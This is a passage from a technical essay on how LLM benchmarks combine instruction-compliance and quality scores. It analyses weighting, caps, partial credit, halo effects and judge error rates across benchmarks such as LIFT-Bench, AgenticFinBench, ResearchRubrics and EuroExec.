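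Even the conversion to a common scale affects the result. The landlord's first letter scores 0.6 for compliance and 4 out of 5 for quality, and the second scores 1 for compliance and 2 out of 5 for quality. Dividing the quality scores by 5 gives 0.8 and 0.4, so both letters average 0.70. But the rubric's lowest mark is 1, so an evaluator could reasonably map 1 to 0 and 5 to 1. The quality scores then become 0.75 and 0.25, and the first letter averages 0.675 while the second averages 0.625. With the compliance gate at 0.8, the first letter scores zero, so the second ranks higher under either conversion.

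With any rule except the weighted mean, the result also depends on whether the evaluator combines the scores for each answer before or after averaging. Suppose half of Model A's answers score 1 for both compliance and quality, and the other half score 0 for both. Half of Model B's answers score 1 for compliance and 0 for quality, and the other half score 0 for compliance and 1 for quality. Both models average 0.5 on each measure, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25 for both. Multiplying the scores for each answer and then averaging gives 0.5 for Model A and 0 for Model B, which never produces a usable answer.

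### Fixed shares in LIFT-Bench

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, use a weighted mean with fixed shares. Their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, gives a model a topic and an outline and asks for a document. Most constraints apply to one section only, such as writing that section in German, and every constraint earns 0 or 1. The score is

> 0.1 × (share of outline constraints met) + 0.9 × (share of body constraints met)

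The outline constraints require the exact title and at least one paragraph in every section, so a document with four sections has five outline constraints. Together they make up 10% of the score, and each is worth 0.1/5, or 0.02. If the body has twelve constraints, each is worth 0.9/12, or 0.075, so missing one loses almost as many points as missing four in the outline. An answer that meets four outline constraints and nine body constraints scores 0.08 + 0.675, or about 0.76. With thirty body constraints, each would be worth only 0.03. Ignoring the outline probably loses more than 10% of the score, because the benchmark checks each body constraint in its own section, and an answer that drops a section is likely to lose those points as well.

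The overall results contain a second set of weights. Eight of LIFT-Bench's ten test sets have an outline. The other two have none, so every constraint applies to the whole document and the score is the share of constraints met. Goldstein's team average the eight, average the two, and then average those two results, so each set without an outline counts four times as much as each set with one. On this overall score, GLM-5.2 beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.82 to 0.80. A plain mean of the ten sets would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by 0.88 to 0.84. Either weighting is defensible, but a reader who sees only the overall score can't tell that the order depends on the weighting.

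Close averages can also hide specific weaknesses. On the sets with outlines, Kimi K3 averages 0.95 and GPT-5.5 0.96. But on constraints that require a code snippet, Kimi K3 scores 0.98, while the other leading models in the same comparison score between 0.73 and 0.83.

### Penalties and caps in AgenticFinBench

A weighted mean lets many small successes make up for one serious failure. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, limit this with penalties and caps. They collected 230 real requests for financial information and had a language model write a rubric for each, in effect a checklist. The positive items add up to 100 points: 20 for completing the task, 35 for explanation and reasoning, 30 for evidence and accuracy, and 15 for scope. Items within each group share its points equally. Negative items describe errors, at three levels:

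| Error level | Penalty | Highest total score allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 12 points | no cap |
| Critical | 25 points | 60 |
| Fundamental | 80 points | 20 |

If *W* is the points from positive items, *D* the total penalty and *M* the lowest cap that applies (100 if none does), the score is

> min(M, max(0, W − D))

One user asks whether Nvidia's share price can keep rising if its price-to-earnings ratio stops rising. The rubric has 23 positive items. Defining the ratio correctly earns 5 points, and so does answering the question directly. Inverting the ratio is a critical error, and saying that the price definitely can't rise is a fundamental error.

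A cap lowered Kimi K3's score on a question that compared two gold investments. Its answer earned 89.89 points on the positive items but advised most individual investors to put 70–80% of the money in one fund and the rest in the other, which that question's rubric lists as a critical error. The answer had already lost 3.75 points on a positive item for the same advice, so the penalty was reduced from 25 to 21.25 to avoid double counting. This brought the score to 68.64, and the cap lowered it to 60. In another case, an answer with 92.50 points misdescribed how a fund picks its stocks. This was a major error, so the score fell by 12 to 80.50 and no cap applied.

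The caps have a limited effect. An answer with a critical error can score at most 75, so the cap of 60 only affects answers that would otherwise score between 60 and 75, and it gives them all 60. The cap of 20 never lowers a score, because subtracting 80 points from 100 already leaves at most 20. Failing a positive item doesn't trigger a cap, so an answer that failed every task-completion item could in principle still score 80, though it would probably fail other items too.

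Zhou and He's team scored the answers on the rubric, then checked their factual claims and deducted points for confirmed errors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run in an agent program called Pi, lost 7.58 points and fell from first place to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's Codex CLI, lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. The DeepSeek configuration is another example of how much a rate per item and a rate per answer can differ. Only 0.62% of its claims were hallucinations, meaning the material it had retrieved didn't support them and outside evidence refuted them. But its answers contained about 127 claims on average, and 41.7% of the answers included at least one hallucination.

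Financial experts compared pairs of answers without seeing the scores. On random pairs, they agreed with the final score 73.3% of the time and with the score before fact-checking 67.8% of the time. When fact-checking reversed the order of a pair, they agreed with the final score in 66.1% of cases and with the earlier score in 19.9%. These results support lowering a total for serious factual errors. They also give some support to scaling penalties by severity, since a flat deduction of 8 points per hallucinated claim matched the experts in only 54.7% of the reversed pairs. The comparison doesn't test the caps, because both scores have them.

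### Adding against multiplying

In *QUIET*, Zou and Xu (2026) object to weighted sums in general, arguing that adding up scores for separate criteria discards the interactions between them. A weighted sum gives the same credit for a given improvement in style whether or not the text does its job. But in a letter about a water shutoff, for example, most tenants would care more about graceful phrasing if the letter also told them when the water would be off.

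Their benchmark for creative writing multiplies instead. A model fills 36 blanks in a mystery story. The blanks form seven groups, and each group has a few constraints, for example that the hero's odd job must follow from a defect in his brain. The score for a group is

> satisfaction × (1 + surprise)

Satisfaction is the average mark on the group's constraints, from 0 to 1. Surprise, also from 0 to 1, measures how far the model's wording is from the average of all twelve models tested. The score is zero if the group meets none of its constraints, however original the wording is, and between 1 and 2 if it meets all of them.

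Multiplying scores still allows trade-offs. Half-met constraints with maximum surprise score 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as fully met constraints with no surprise. QUIET also averages the constraints within each group and sums the seven groups, so a model can make up for a failed constraint elsewhere in the story.

Zou and Xu tried 14 variants of the formula, and the choice made only a modest difference. When they took the lowest constraint mark in each group instead of the mean, the new model ranking had a correlation of 0.881 with the original (1 would be an identical order). However, every formula they tried for combining satisfaction and surprise gives zero when satisfaction is zero, and none simply adds the two, so the stability they report doesn't resolve their own objection. As a rough check, adding each model's published averages for satisfaction and surprise moves GLM-5.1 from third to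 first and Claude Opus 4.6 from fourth to seventh, but GPT-3.5 Turbo stays last and the correlation with the published ranking is about 0.87. The test uses a single story, and its three LLM judges agreed only weakly (an alpha of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement), so shifts of a few places may be noise.

A designer can also account for an interaction in a summed score by making the combination its own item. The landlord's checklist, for example, has a single item for the date and the hours, since either one is of little use to a tenant without the other. This only works for interactions that someone anticipated. Multiplying compliance by quality works for every answer, but it only makes sense if all compliance failures reduce the value of good writing in the same proportion, which is hard to believe of a letter with 155 words instead of 150.

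### The case for one score

Goldstein and colleagues defend a single score on different grounds. LIFT-Bench includes content requirements in its checklist, whereas IFEval ignores whether an answer did the task. In one prompt, a section on the Ice Hockey World Championships must trace the tournament's origins, discuss its significance, be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. German filler that repeats the word often enough still fails the first two of these four constraints, so detecting it doesn't require a separate quality score. The developer gets one number that can serve as both a benchmark result and a training reward.

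This does reduce how much a score can conceal, but by less than Goldstein's team claim. They write that an answer which satisfies every formatting constraint without a meaningful document scores close to zero. That is true of an answer that only reproduces the outline, which scores 0.1. But a program also checks many of the body constraints, such as language, capital letters and the number of emoji, and the benchmark's settings allow about as many of these per section as constraints that need a judge. If the split is even, an answer that meets the outline and all the program-checked constraints but has none of the required content scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

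The content constraints are also easier to pass than they should be. An LLM judge scores each from 1 to 5, and the benchmark counts a 4 or 5 as a pass. When people checked 305 of these verdicts, they found the judge had passed 45 of the 78 texts that should have failed, but had failed only 6 of the 227 that should have passed. A text can also cover the required content without being well written, as the landlord's second letter shows.

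### When a separate score adds information

Exam designers have a related problem. Candidates and schools want a subscore for each subject, but a subscore based on a few questions may mostly reflect luck, and one that closely tracks the total adds nothing to it. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2005) proposed guidelines for deciding which subscores to report, and a journal version followed in 2008. His method estimates each candidate's *true subscore*, roughly the average they would get over many equivalent tests, once from the observed subscore and once from the total. The subscore adds value only if the estimates based on it have the smaller average squared error.

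Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, work through an exam for primary school teachers. An imaginary candidate gets 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and 75 in total, where the average is 78.6. The estimate from her mathematics score moves it towards the average in proportion to the score's *reliability*, the share of the variation between candidates that reflects real differences rather than chance. Here that is 0.85:

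> from the subscore: 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1
>
> from the total: 19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3

The 0.31 depends on how closely mathematics scores and totals correlate. Haberman compares the two methods over all candidates using a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, which for the subscore equals its reliability. In mathematics the subscore gets 0.85 and the total 0.76, so the subscore is worth reporting. In the other three subjects, the total is a better guide to candidates' ability in the subject than the subscore is (0.72 against 0.71 in reading, 0.74 against 0.67 in social studies, and 0.79 against 0.72 in science). Sinharay's team cite a survey of 25 exams, 16 of which had no subscore that added value.

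A subscore therefore has to be both reliable and distinct from the rest of the test. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, put the two conditions into an approximate formula based on simulations:

> value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation with the rest of the test

Whether a subscore is worth reporting can be estimated with a formula that uses its reliability and its correlation with the rest of the total, corrected for the unreliability of both scores. A value above 1 means that the subscore is worth reporting. Suppose a benchmark's total consists of compliance and quality, and the compliance score has a reliability of 0.8. If its corrected correlation with quality is 0.5, the value is 1.22 and the benchmark should report compliance separately. If the correlation is 0.9, the value is 0.96 and the total predicts compliance better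 than the compliance score does. The break-even correlation is about 0.83, and it drops to about 0.60 if the reliability is 0.5. The formula comes from work on licensing exams, so these figures are only a rough guide for LLM benchmarks.

A model's compliance score usually averages hundreds of prompts, so it is probably quite reliable. It is less clear how distinct the score is from quality, and this will vary with the models compared. On a leaderboard that runs from tiny models to the best available, the strong models are likely to lead on both scores, so the correlation will be high. Among a few models of similar strength, it may be much lower. Overlap between the checklist and the rubric also raises the correlation, and could make compliance look redundant only because of how the scoring was designed.

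Reliability also depends on the answers being scored. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short answers against ten-item checklists. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed from one another. With the same checklist and judge, a compliance score could therefore pass Haberman's test on a varied set of answers and fail it on a uniform set. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) adds that the test doesn't account for sampling variability, which would be a serious weakness on a benchmark with only a dozen models.

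Haberman's test is also based on average error across everyone tested. If most models on a leaderboard are about as good at compliance as at quality, the total will predict both scores well and the test may not support reporting them separately. The total would still be misleading for a model like A, with 0.60 for compliance and 0.90 for quality, and the landlord choosing a model from that leaderboard would have no warning about the missing phone numbers.

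## Studies of graders, on partial credit and on keeping criteria apart

The calculations so far depend on the marks being correct. But a grader has to decide whether a thin budget section deserves half a mark or none, and mark a letter's clarity without letting the missing phone number affect the score. If graders can't do both reliably, scoring compliance and quality separately gives readers a second number but little extra information.

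### Two grades or three

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well LLM judges agree with people when partial credit is allowed. Its benchmark has 101 prompts that ask for long research reports. Each prompt has 20 to 43 human-written criteria, for a total of 2,593. One expert drafted the prompt and its criteria, a second sent them back for revision until both approved, and a third made the final adjustments. The experts were people with strong science or engineering backgrounds who were familiar with the topic, rather than specialists in it.

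Each list is a checklist written for a single prompt, but many of its items would belong on a quality rubric in other benchmarks. An explicit criterion might require the report to compare two products and make a recommendation, and an implicit one might require an explanation of a medical treatment to mention side effects. The remaining criteria cover how well the report connects its sources, cites them and organises the material, and whether it respects restrictions such as a forbidden topic. Sharma's team call the resulting score "compliance", but it combines compliance with quality.

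Every criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 are for mandatory criteria, and negative weights are for errors. A judge marks each criterion as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). The score is the usual weighted mean, except that the denominator includes only the positive weights. With positive weights of 5, 4 and 3, a report that satisfies the first criterion, half satisfies the second and misses the third gets (5 + 2) / 12, or 0.58. If half marks count as zero, it gets 5/12, or 0.42. Sharma's team give both versions for three commercial systems:

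| System | Half marks count as 0.5 | Half marks count as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.664 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.566 | 0.487 |

Even the best system scores below 68%, and the systems rank in the same order in both columns. The columns differ by half the weight of the partially satisfied criteria, so these criteria carried about 12% of the available weight in Gemini's reports and 16% in Perplexity's (ignoring half marks on errors).

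Implicit criteria and criteria about connecting sources accounted for 45–50% of all failures. That doesn't quite show that they are the hardest, because implicit criteria are among the most common on the lists, and a category with many criteria will produce many failures even if each is only averagely difficult. Most failures on implicit criteria were on optional ones. Sharma and colleagues point out that an overall score of 60% could mean that a report has dangerous gaps or that it only lacks polish.

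To check the judges, nine annotators marked all 303 reports by hand. The measure of agreement is *macro F1*, the mean of the F1 scores for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the verdict "satisfied", *precision* is the share of the judge's "satisfied" verdicts that the human also gave, and *recall* is the share of the human's "satisfied" verdicts that the judge also gave.

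The three LLM judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 with two grades, and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

Agreement drops partly because a guess is less likely to match the humans' grade when there are three grades instead of two. A grader who guessed, using each grade as often as the humans did, would agree with them about 1/2 of the time with two grades and 1/3 with three. On average, the judges got 46% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement with two grades and 32% with three, so correcting for guessing narrows the gap from about 19 points to 14.

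More importantly, the judges never graded on a two-grade scale. Sharma's team took the three-grade verdicts and merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied", which erases every disagreement between those two verdicts. An invented example with 100 criteria shows how much this can do:

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: satisfied | 46 | 7 | 2 |
| Human: partially | 5 | 5 | 5 |
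| Human: not | 3 | 6 | 21 |

The F1 scores are 0.84 for "satisfied", 0.30 for "partially" and 0.72 for "not", so macro F1 is 0.62. Merging two of the grades raises macro F1 to 0.83, with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.81, but the judge's marks are no closer to the human's. The average error is 0.165 with three grades (23 marks off by half a point and 5 by a full point) and 0.17 with two (17 marks off by a full point). Half marks produce more disagreements, but most of them are smaller, and macro F1 counts small and large disagreements equally.

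The result shows that people and judges have trouble agreeing on which criteria are partly met. It doesn't show that totals with half marks are less accurate, which would require comparing each system's total under the judge with its total under the annotators. The claim about discriminative power has slightly better support. Gemini's lead over Perplexity is 0.128 without half marks and 0.111 with them, so half marks didn't spread the systems out. This is a weak test, though, because there are only three systems and their order is the same both times.

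The wording of the criteria affected agreement about as much as the number of grades did. On Gemini's reports, adding a few short examples to the criteria raised two-grade agreement from 0.73 to 0.76. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, agreement fell from 0.76 to 0.56.

### Which way to merge a half mark

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) recommends the opposite, keeping the half mark. The benchmark concerns tool use rather than prose. A model receives a request and a list of software functions, and plans which functions to call. LLM judges give the plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four aspects: the choice of functions, the names of the inputs, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request. A program scores the same aspects by comparing the plan with a correct one. A judge's agreement with the program is 1 minus the average distance between their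 marks.

When Verma's team turned every half mark into a 0 or a 1, the new ranking of the six judges was almost unrelated to the old one (rank correlation 0.03).

| Judge | Share of half marks | Agreement with three grades | Agreement after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 15.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0% | 87.5% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 84.8% | 96.6% |
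| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 84.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

The merging rule produced much of the change, so this is weaker evidence that half marks carry information than it looks. The rule turns a half mark into 0 if the program's score is below 0.5 and into 1 otherwise, so a half mark always counts as correct. A judge that answered 0.5 to everything would get 100%. The two judges that used the most half marks gained the most and moved to the top. Verma's team acknowledge that the rule inflates these scores, but they take the change in ranking as a reason to keep three grades. A fairer test would turn all half marks into 0, or all into 1, regardless of the program's score.

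Their tables of paired verdicts allow a version of that test, although only for agreement between judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and 97% of their disagreements involved a half mark. If half marks count as failures, as in ResearchRubrics, the two judges agree 73% of the time. If half marks count as passes, they agree 97% of the time. Their most common disagreement was over plans that Claude gave full marks and GPT-OSS-20B gave half, and counting a half as a failure turns that into a disagreement between pass and fail. (The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, since almost every plan would then pass and two careless judges would agree nearly as often.)

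Dropping partial credit therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity. Someone still has to decide whether a letter passes if it gives the date of the shut-off but not the hours. If the checklist doesn't specify this, each judge will decide separately, and a pass-or-fail score will hide the differences in how they decided.

### Wider scales

Quality rubrics usually have more than three grades. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLMs rate 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 if two raters give identical numbers and falls if they order the items differently or one is consistently harsher. The intraclass correlation between the average human rating and the average LLM rating was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840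 on 0–100.

These differences are small, and they don't show that fewer grades are better. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a 0–5 rater could give a 3.7 and make distinctions as fine as on the 0–100 scale. Agreement depended far more on the type of task than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, 0.582 for the quality of summaries and 0.517 for open-ended answers from MT-Bench. These figures are rough because each benchmark had 25 items, but the differences between tasks are large.

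The LLMs also disagreed with one another about quality. On summaries, the reliability of the six LLMs' average rating was 0.573, compared with 0.930 for the twelve humans. The LLMs' reliability over all six benchmarks together was 0.944, because the easier tasks masked the disagreement on summaries. If a benchmark reports compliance and quality separately, its judge may therefore be much less reliable on quality. A small average error gives little reassurance, because a judge can be close to the human ratings on every answer and still be poor at telling the answers apart if they are all about equally good. On MT-Bench, the average LLM rating was within 8.5% of the scale's range from the average human rating, but agreement was only 0.517.

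Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on single checklist criteria in medicine and science. They tested two judges in four settings each. Ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but more accurate in three of the four with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Ratings were more repeatable in seven of the eight settings and left fewer answers tied in all eight.

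A finer scale can therefore separate answers that receive the same true/false verdicts without being more accurate about whether each criterion is met. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority vote of three stronger LLMs, so the comparison won't reveal any errors those models share with the judge.

Another option is to write partial credit into the checklist, so that the judge doesn't have to decide how much an incomplete answer deserves. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* because they consider judges far more reliable on simple yes/no checks. For a question about which dishes use an ingredient, they might list seven acceptable dishes. One important check is whether the answer names at least two, and seven less important checks cover one dish each. Naming two dishes meets the main requirement, and naming five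 earns more credit.

Yet even this benchmark keeps a half mark, for an answer that gives, say, the right genus of a plant but not the species. It also has a verdict for answers that contradict the facts. With *M* checks met, *P* partly met, *S* missing and *C* contradicted, the score for a group of equally important checks is

> (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

Suppose an answer meets seven of ten checks and earns half credit on two. If it leaves out the tenth, it scores 8/10, or 0.80. If it gets the tenth wrong, it scores 6/11, or about 0.55. A pass-or-fail item would give both answers the same score, although a letter with the wrong date would leave tenants worse off than one with no date.

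### Measuring a halo effect

Partial credit concerns one item at a time. Separate scores also require that a grader's opinion of one criterion doesn't affect the marks on the others. Correlated marks alone don't prove such an effect, because people who organise an essay well often write clear sentences too, and an accurate grader would reward both.

To isolate the halo effect, researchers predict each mark from the essay's general level, the grader's severity and the criterion's difficulty. They subtract the prediction from the actual mark to get a *residual*, then correlate each grader's residuals across criteria. If a grader gives one essay a point more than predicted for organisation, clarity and economy, and the next essay a point less for all three, the correlation is high. If the grader is generous about one essay's organisation but strict about its clarity, and the pattern varies from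 essay to essay, the average correlation will be near zero.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used this measure in an audit with preregistered hypotheses. Twelve LLM judges marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam, on its five official competencies. Their residual correlation averaged 0.264, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

Each Portuguese essay came with only one set of human marks and no record of who gave them, so Sunkavalli took the human comparison from two sets of English school essays that trained raters had marked on several traits. The raters' residual correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and about 0.26 on the other, and 0.148 overall. The registered test required the judges' correlation to exceed the humans' by more than 0.10. The difference was 0.116, which narrowly supported the hypothesis that LLM judges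 show more halo than people.

But the judges and the humans had marked different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. After seeing this result, Sunkavalli had the judges mark the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed all the marks together.

| Residual correlation | First English set | Second English set |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, range | 0.07–0.36 | 0.27–0.58 |
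| LLM judges, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| The two human raters | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the joint analysis, the humans showed more halo than most of the judges, and no judge exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set. The humans' figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, although only the analysis had changed. This is probably because residuals depend on which other raters are included. When the human raters are analysed alone, their shared opinion determines each essay's general level, but in the joint analysis the LLM judges outnumber them. If both humans like an essay that the judges dislike, the humans' marks will be above the prediction on every trait, which looks like a halo effect even if the humans are right.

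The second comparison is therefore better matched, but it may overstate halo in humans. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the matched comparison with a registered plan, and adds that the second test might never have been run if the first had clearly failed. Still, the audit shows that LLM judges' marks on separate criteria share something beyond the essay's general level. It doesn't measure leakage between a checklist and a quality rubric, since all the criteria belonged to one rubric.

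### One criterion per call

An evaluator can give an LLM judge the text with the whole rubric and ask for every mark at once, or call the judge separately for each criterion. With separate calls, the judge doesn't see its mark for clarity when it marks organisation.

Sunkavalli tried this with six low-cost judges on the Portuguese essays. Separate calls reduced the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. Some halo may remain because the judge still reads the whole essay in each call and can form a general impression. The drop may also not reflect less halo, because the residuals would become less correlated even if separate calls only made the marks more random.

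Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and found that judging all the criteria in one call lowered it in seven of eight settings and made verdicts less repeatable in seven. This suggests that separate calls do more than add noise, at least for checklist criteria, although the labels treated as correct again came from LLMs.

The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, also became more lenient when it judged the whole list in one call. It accepted more criteria at every position, but the increase was much larger near the beginning and in the middle than near the end, so a compliance score from such a judge would depend partly on the order of the checklist. The stronger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

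With more recent judges, the choice may matter less for some purposes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether LLM judges could be replaced by cheaper "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways on 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, all with human labels, and their main conclusions were the same either way. That isn't evidence against a halo effect, since two ways of judging can be about equally accurate overall while one links the marks more closely.

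Rao and Callison-Burch still treat separate calls as the primary method, citing the risk of halo effects. They note that separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria but raise the cost by much less. The extra cost seems justified for a benchmark that reports compliance and quality separately. At a minimum, the evaluator should put the checklist and the quality rubric in different calls, so that the judge hasn't already recorded a failed constraint when it scores the writing.

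### How well judges catch violations

Separate calls help little if the judge gets the individual constraints wrong. In IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues compared 22 judges' verdicts with human labels and reported separate F1 scores for constraints that answers met and constraints they violated. They also used a rank correlation to measure how well each judge ranked several answers to the same instruction.

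| Judge | F1 on met constraints | F1 on violated constraints | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

The first column overstates how well the judges perform. The answers met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as met would have an F1 of about 0.85 on met constraints and zero on violated ones. On met constraints, Qwen-2.5-72B scores slightly below that baseline, and even DeepSeek-V3.2 scores only about 0.03 above it.

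A judge's two F1 scores and the 74.6% figure together imply roughly how often it makes each kind of mistake. Gemini-3-Pro, the best of the 22, caught about 60% of violations and wrongly failed about 5% of the constraints that answers had met. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught about 37% and wrongly failed about 4%. People caught about 68% and wrongly failed about 5%, and two annotators working independently initially agreed at a kappa of 0.67. Newer judges may well do better, but Wen's team found that judges did worse on instructions with more constraints and on better answers, so harder benchmarks and stronger models may offset some of the improvement.

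### What a small gap can mean

Suppose a leaderboard puts one model two points ahead of another in compliance. If the judge catches a share *h* of violations and wrongly fails a share *f* of met constraints, then

> reported compliance = true compliance × (1 − f) + (1 − true compliance) × (1 − h)

If *h* and *f* are the same for both models, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by *h* − *f*. A true gap of 10 points would appear as about 5.5 points with Gemini-3-Pro's error rates and about 3.3 with DeepSeek-V3.2's.

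A measured gap can also appear when there is no real one. Suppose two models each meet 75% of their constraints, but the judge catches 50% of the violations in the smoother writing and 60% in the other. The model that writes more smoothly will score 2.5 points higher for compliance. A halo effect from writing quality could bias compliance scores in this way, and adding more prompts wouldn't remove the bias. More prompts only reduce the error from the choice of tasks, which can be just as large. In ResearchRubrics, Gemini leads OpenAI by 0.013 over 101 prompts. If the difference between the two systems has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, which would be unremarkable, the standard error of the average difference is 0.02.

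Quality scores also depend on how severe the judge is. On the Portuguese essays, the average marks from Sunkavalli's twelve judges spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all twelve correlated about equally well with the human marks (0.47–0.56). Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points on the same essays. If a leaderboard changed its judge between two entries, a gap of a few points wouldn't show which entry was better. Similarly, a model that scores 0.80 for compliance and 0.76 for quality isn't necessarily better at following instructions than at writing, because a more lenient judge of quality could reverse the order.

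Agreement from a second LLM judge is weaker confirmation than it seems. When the decision model Jev was most confident but wrong, the LLM judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Averaging repeated calls to one judge makes the marks more stable but doesn't correct their bias. Before reading much into a gap of two or three points between two models, an evaluator would need people to check a sample of both models' answers, including constraints the judge marked as met.

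## Experts who graded the same answers with a checklist and a rubric

In EuroExec, human experts graded every answer with both a checklist and a rubric. Arnal and colleagues recruited 47 professionals in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. Six models answered every question. Two experts from the relevant field graded each answer independently, without knowing which model had written it. Each grader needed about five hours to grade the six answers to one question, and the project took more than 4,000 hours.

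In one question, the CEO of a German grocery chain asks for a one-page memo recommending one of three plans. Two are ways of expanding into Italy, and the third mainly invests in the German stores. The board wants revenue to grow by 20% and the profit margin to rise from 6% to 7% within five years, and debt can't exceed four times earnings.

The quality rubric has the same five attributes for every question, each rated from 1 to 5. *Domain* is whether the facts, figures and frameworks are right, and *Localization* is whether the answer follows local rules and customs. *Reasoning* covers the logic and whether the recommendation respects the constraints in the question. *Communication* is whether the answer is clear and concise enough for an executive, and *Actionability* is whether it gives a concrete, realistic plan.

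Each question has a checklist of 5 to 10 items, written by the same person who wrote the question. Graders mark each item as a hit (1 point), a partial (0.5) or a miss (0). The grocery question has eight items. One requires the memo to estimate how much Italy will add to revenue and profit after five years, and another requires it to compare labour costs with and without the expansion. Finally, graders rank all the answers to a question by preference.

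### Nearly level on one score and far behind on the other

Over all 413 questions, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best averages of the six models, with 4.14 on the rubric and 61.9% on the checklist. For 33 of the questions, the authors also wrote their own answers, and other experts graded these blind along with the models' answers. The paper's main table lists the human scores above the models' scores for the full set. But the models did worse on those 33 questions than on the rest, so the fairer comparison is on the same 33:

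| Answers from | Rubric (1–5) | Checklist | Ranked first | Solve Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.33 | 94.9% | 74.2% | 92.4% |
| Fable 5 | 4.04 | 54.8% | 9.1% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.80 | 51.0% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.62 | 46.6% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.50 | 45.3% | 4.5% | 24.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.16 | 37.8% | 1.5% | 12.1% |
| Mistral Large | 3.05 | 36.9% | 1.5% | 13.6% |

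Fable 5 seems almost level with the experts on the rubric but is far behind them on the checklist. On the rubric, it trails them by 0.29 points, not much more than its 0.24-point lead over GPT-5.5. On the checklist, it trails them by 40.1 percentage points and leads GPT-5.5 by 3.8.

The experts' answers scored 4.33 on the rubric and met 95% of their checklist items. A straight line fitted through the six models' averages predicts about 60% at that rubric score. Whatever the experts did differently had little effect on their rubric scores.

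The checklist adds much less when comparing models. Over the full set, both instruments ranked the six models in the same order, and the models' average scores on the two had a correlation of 0.98. But only the checklist shows that even the best model's answers typically lacked more than a third of what the question's author considered essential.

### What Solve Rate reveals and conceals

Arnal and colleagues count a question as solved if the answer's mean rubric score is at least 3.0 and it meets at least 60% of the checklist. The *Solve Rate* is the share of questions solved. The two graders' verdicts seem to count separately, because changing one verdict on the 33 questions changes the rate by 1.5 percentage points, or 1/66.

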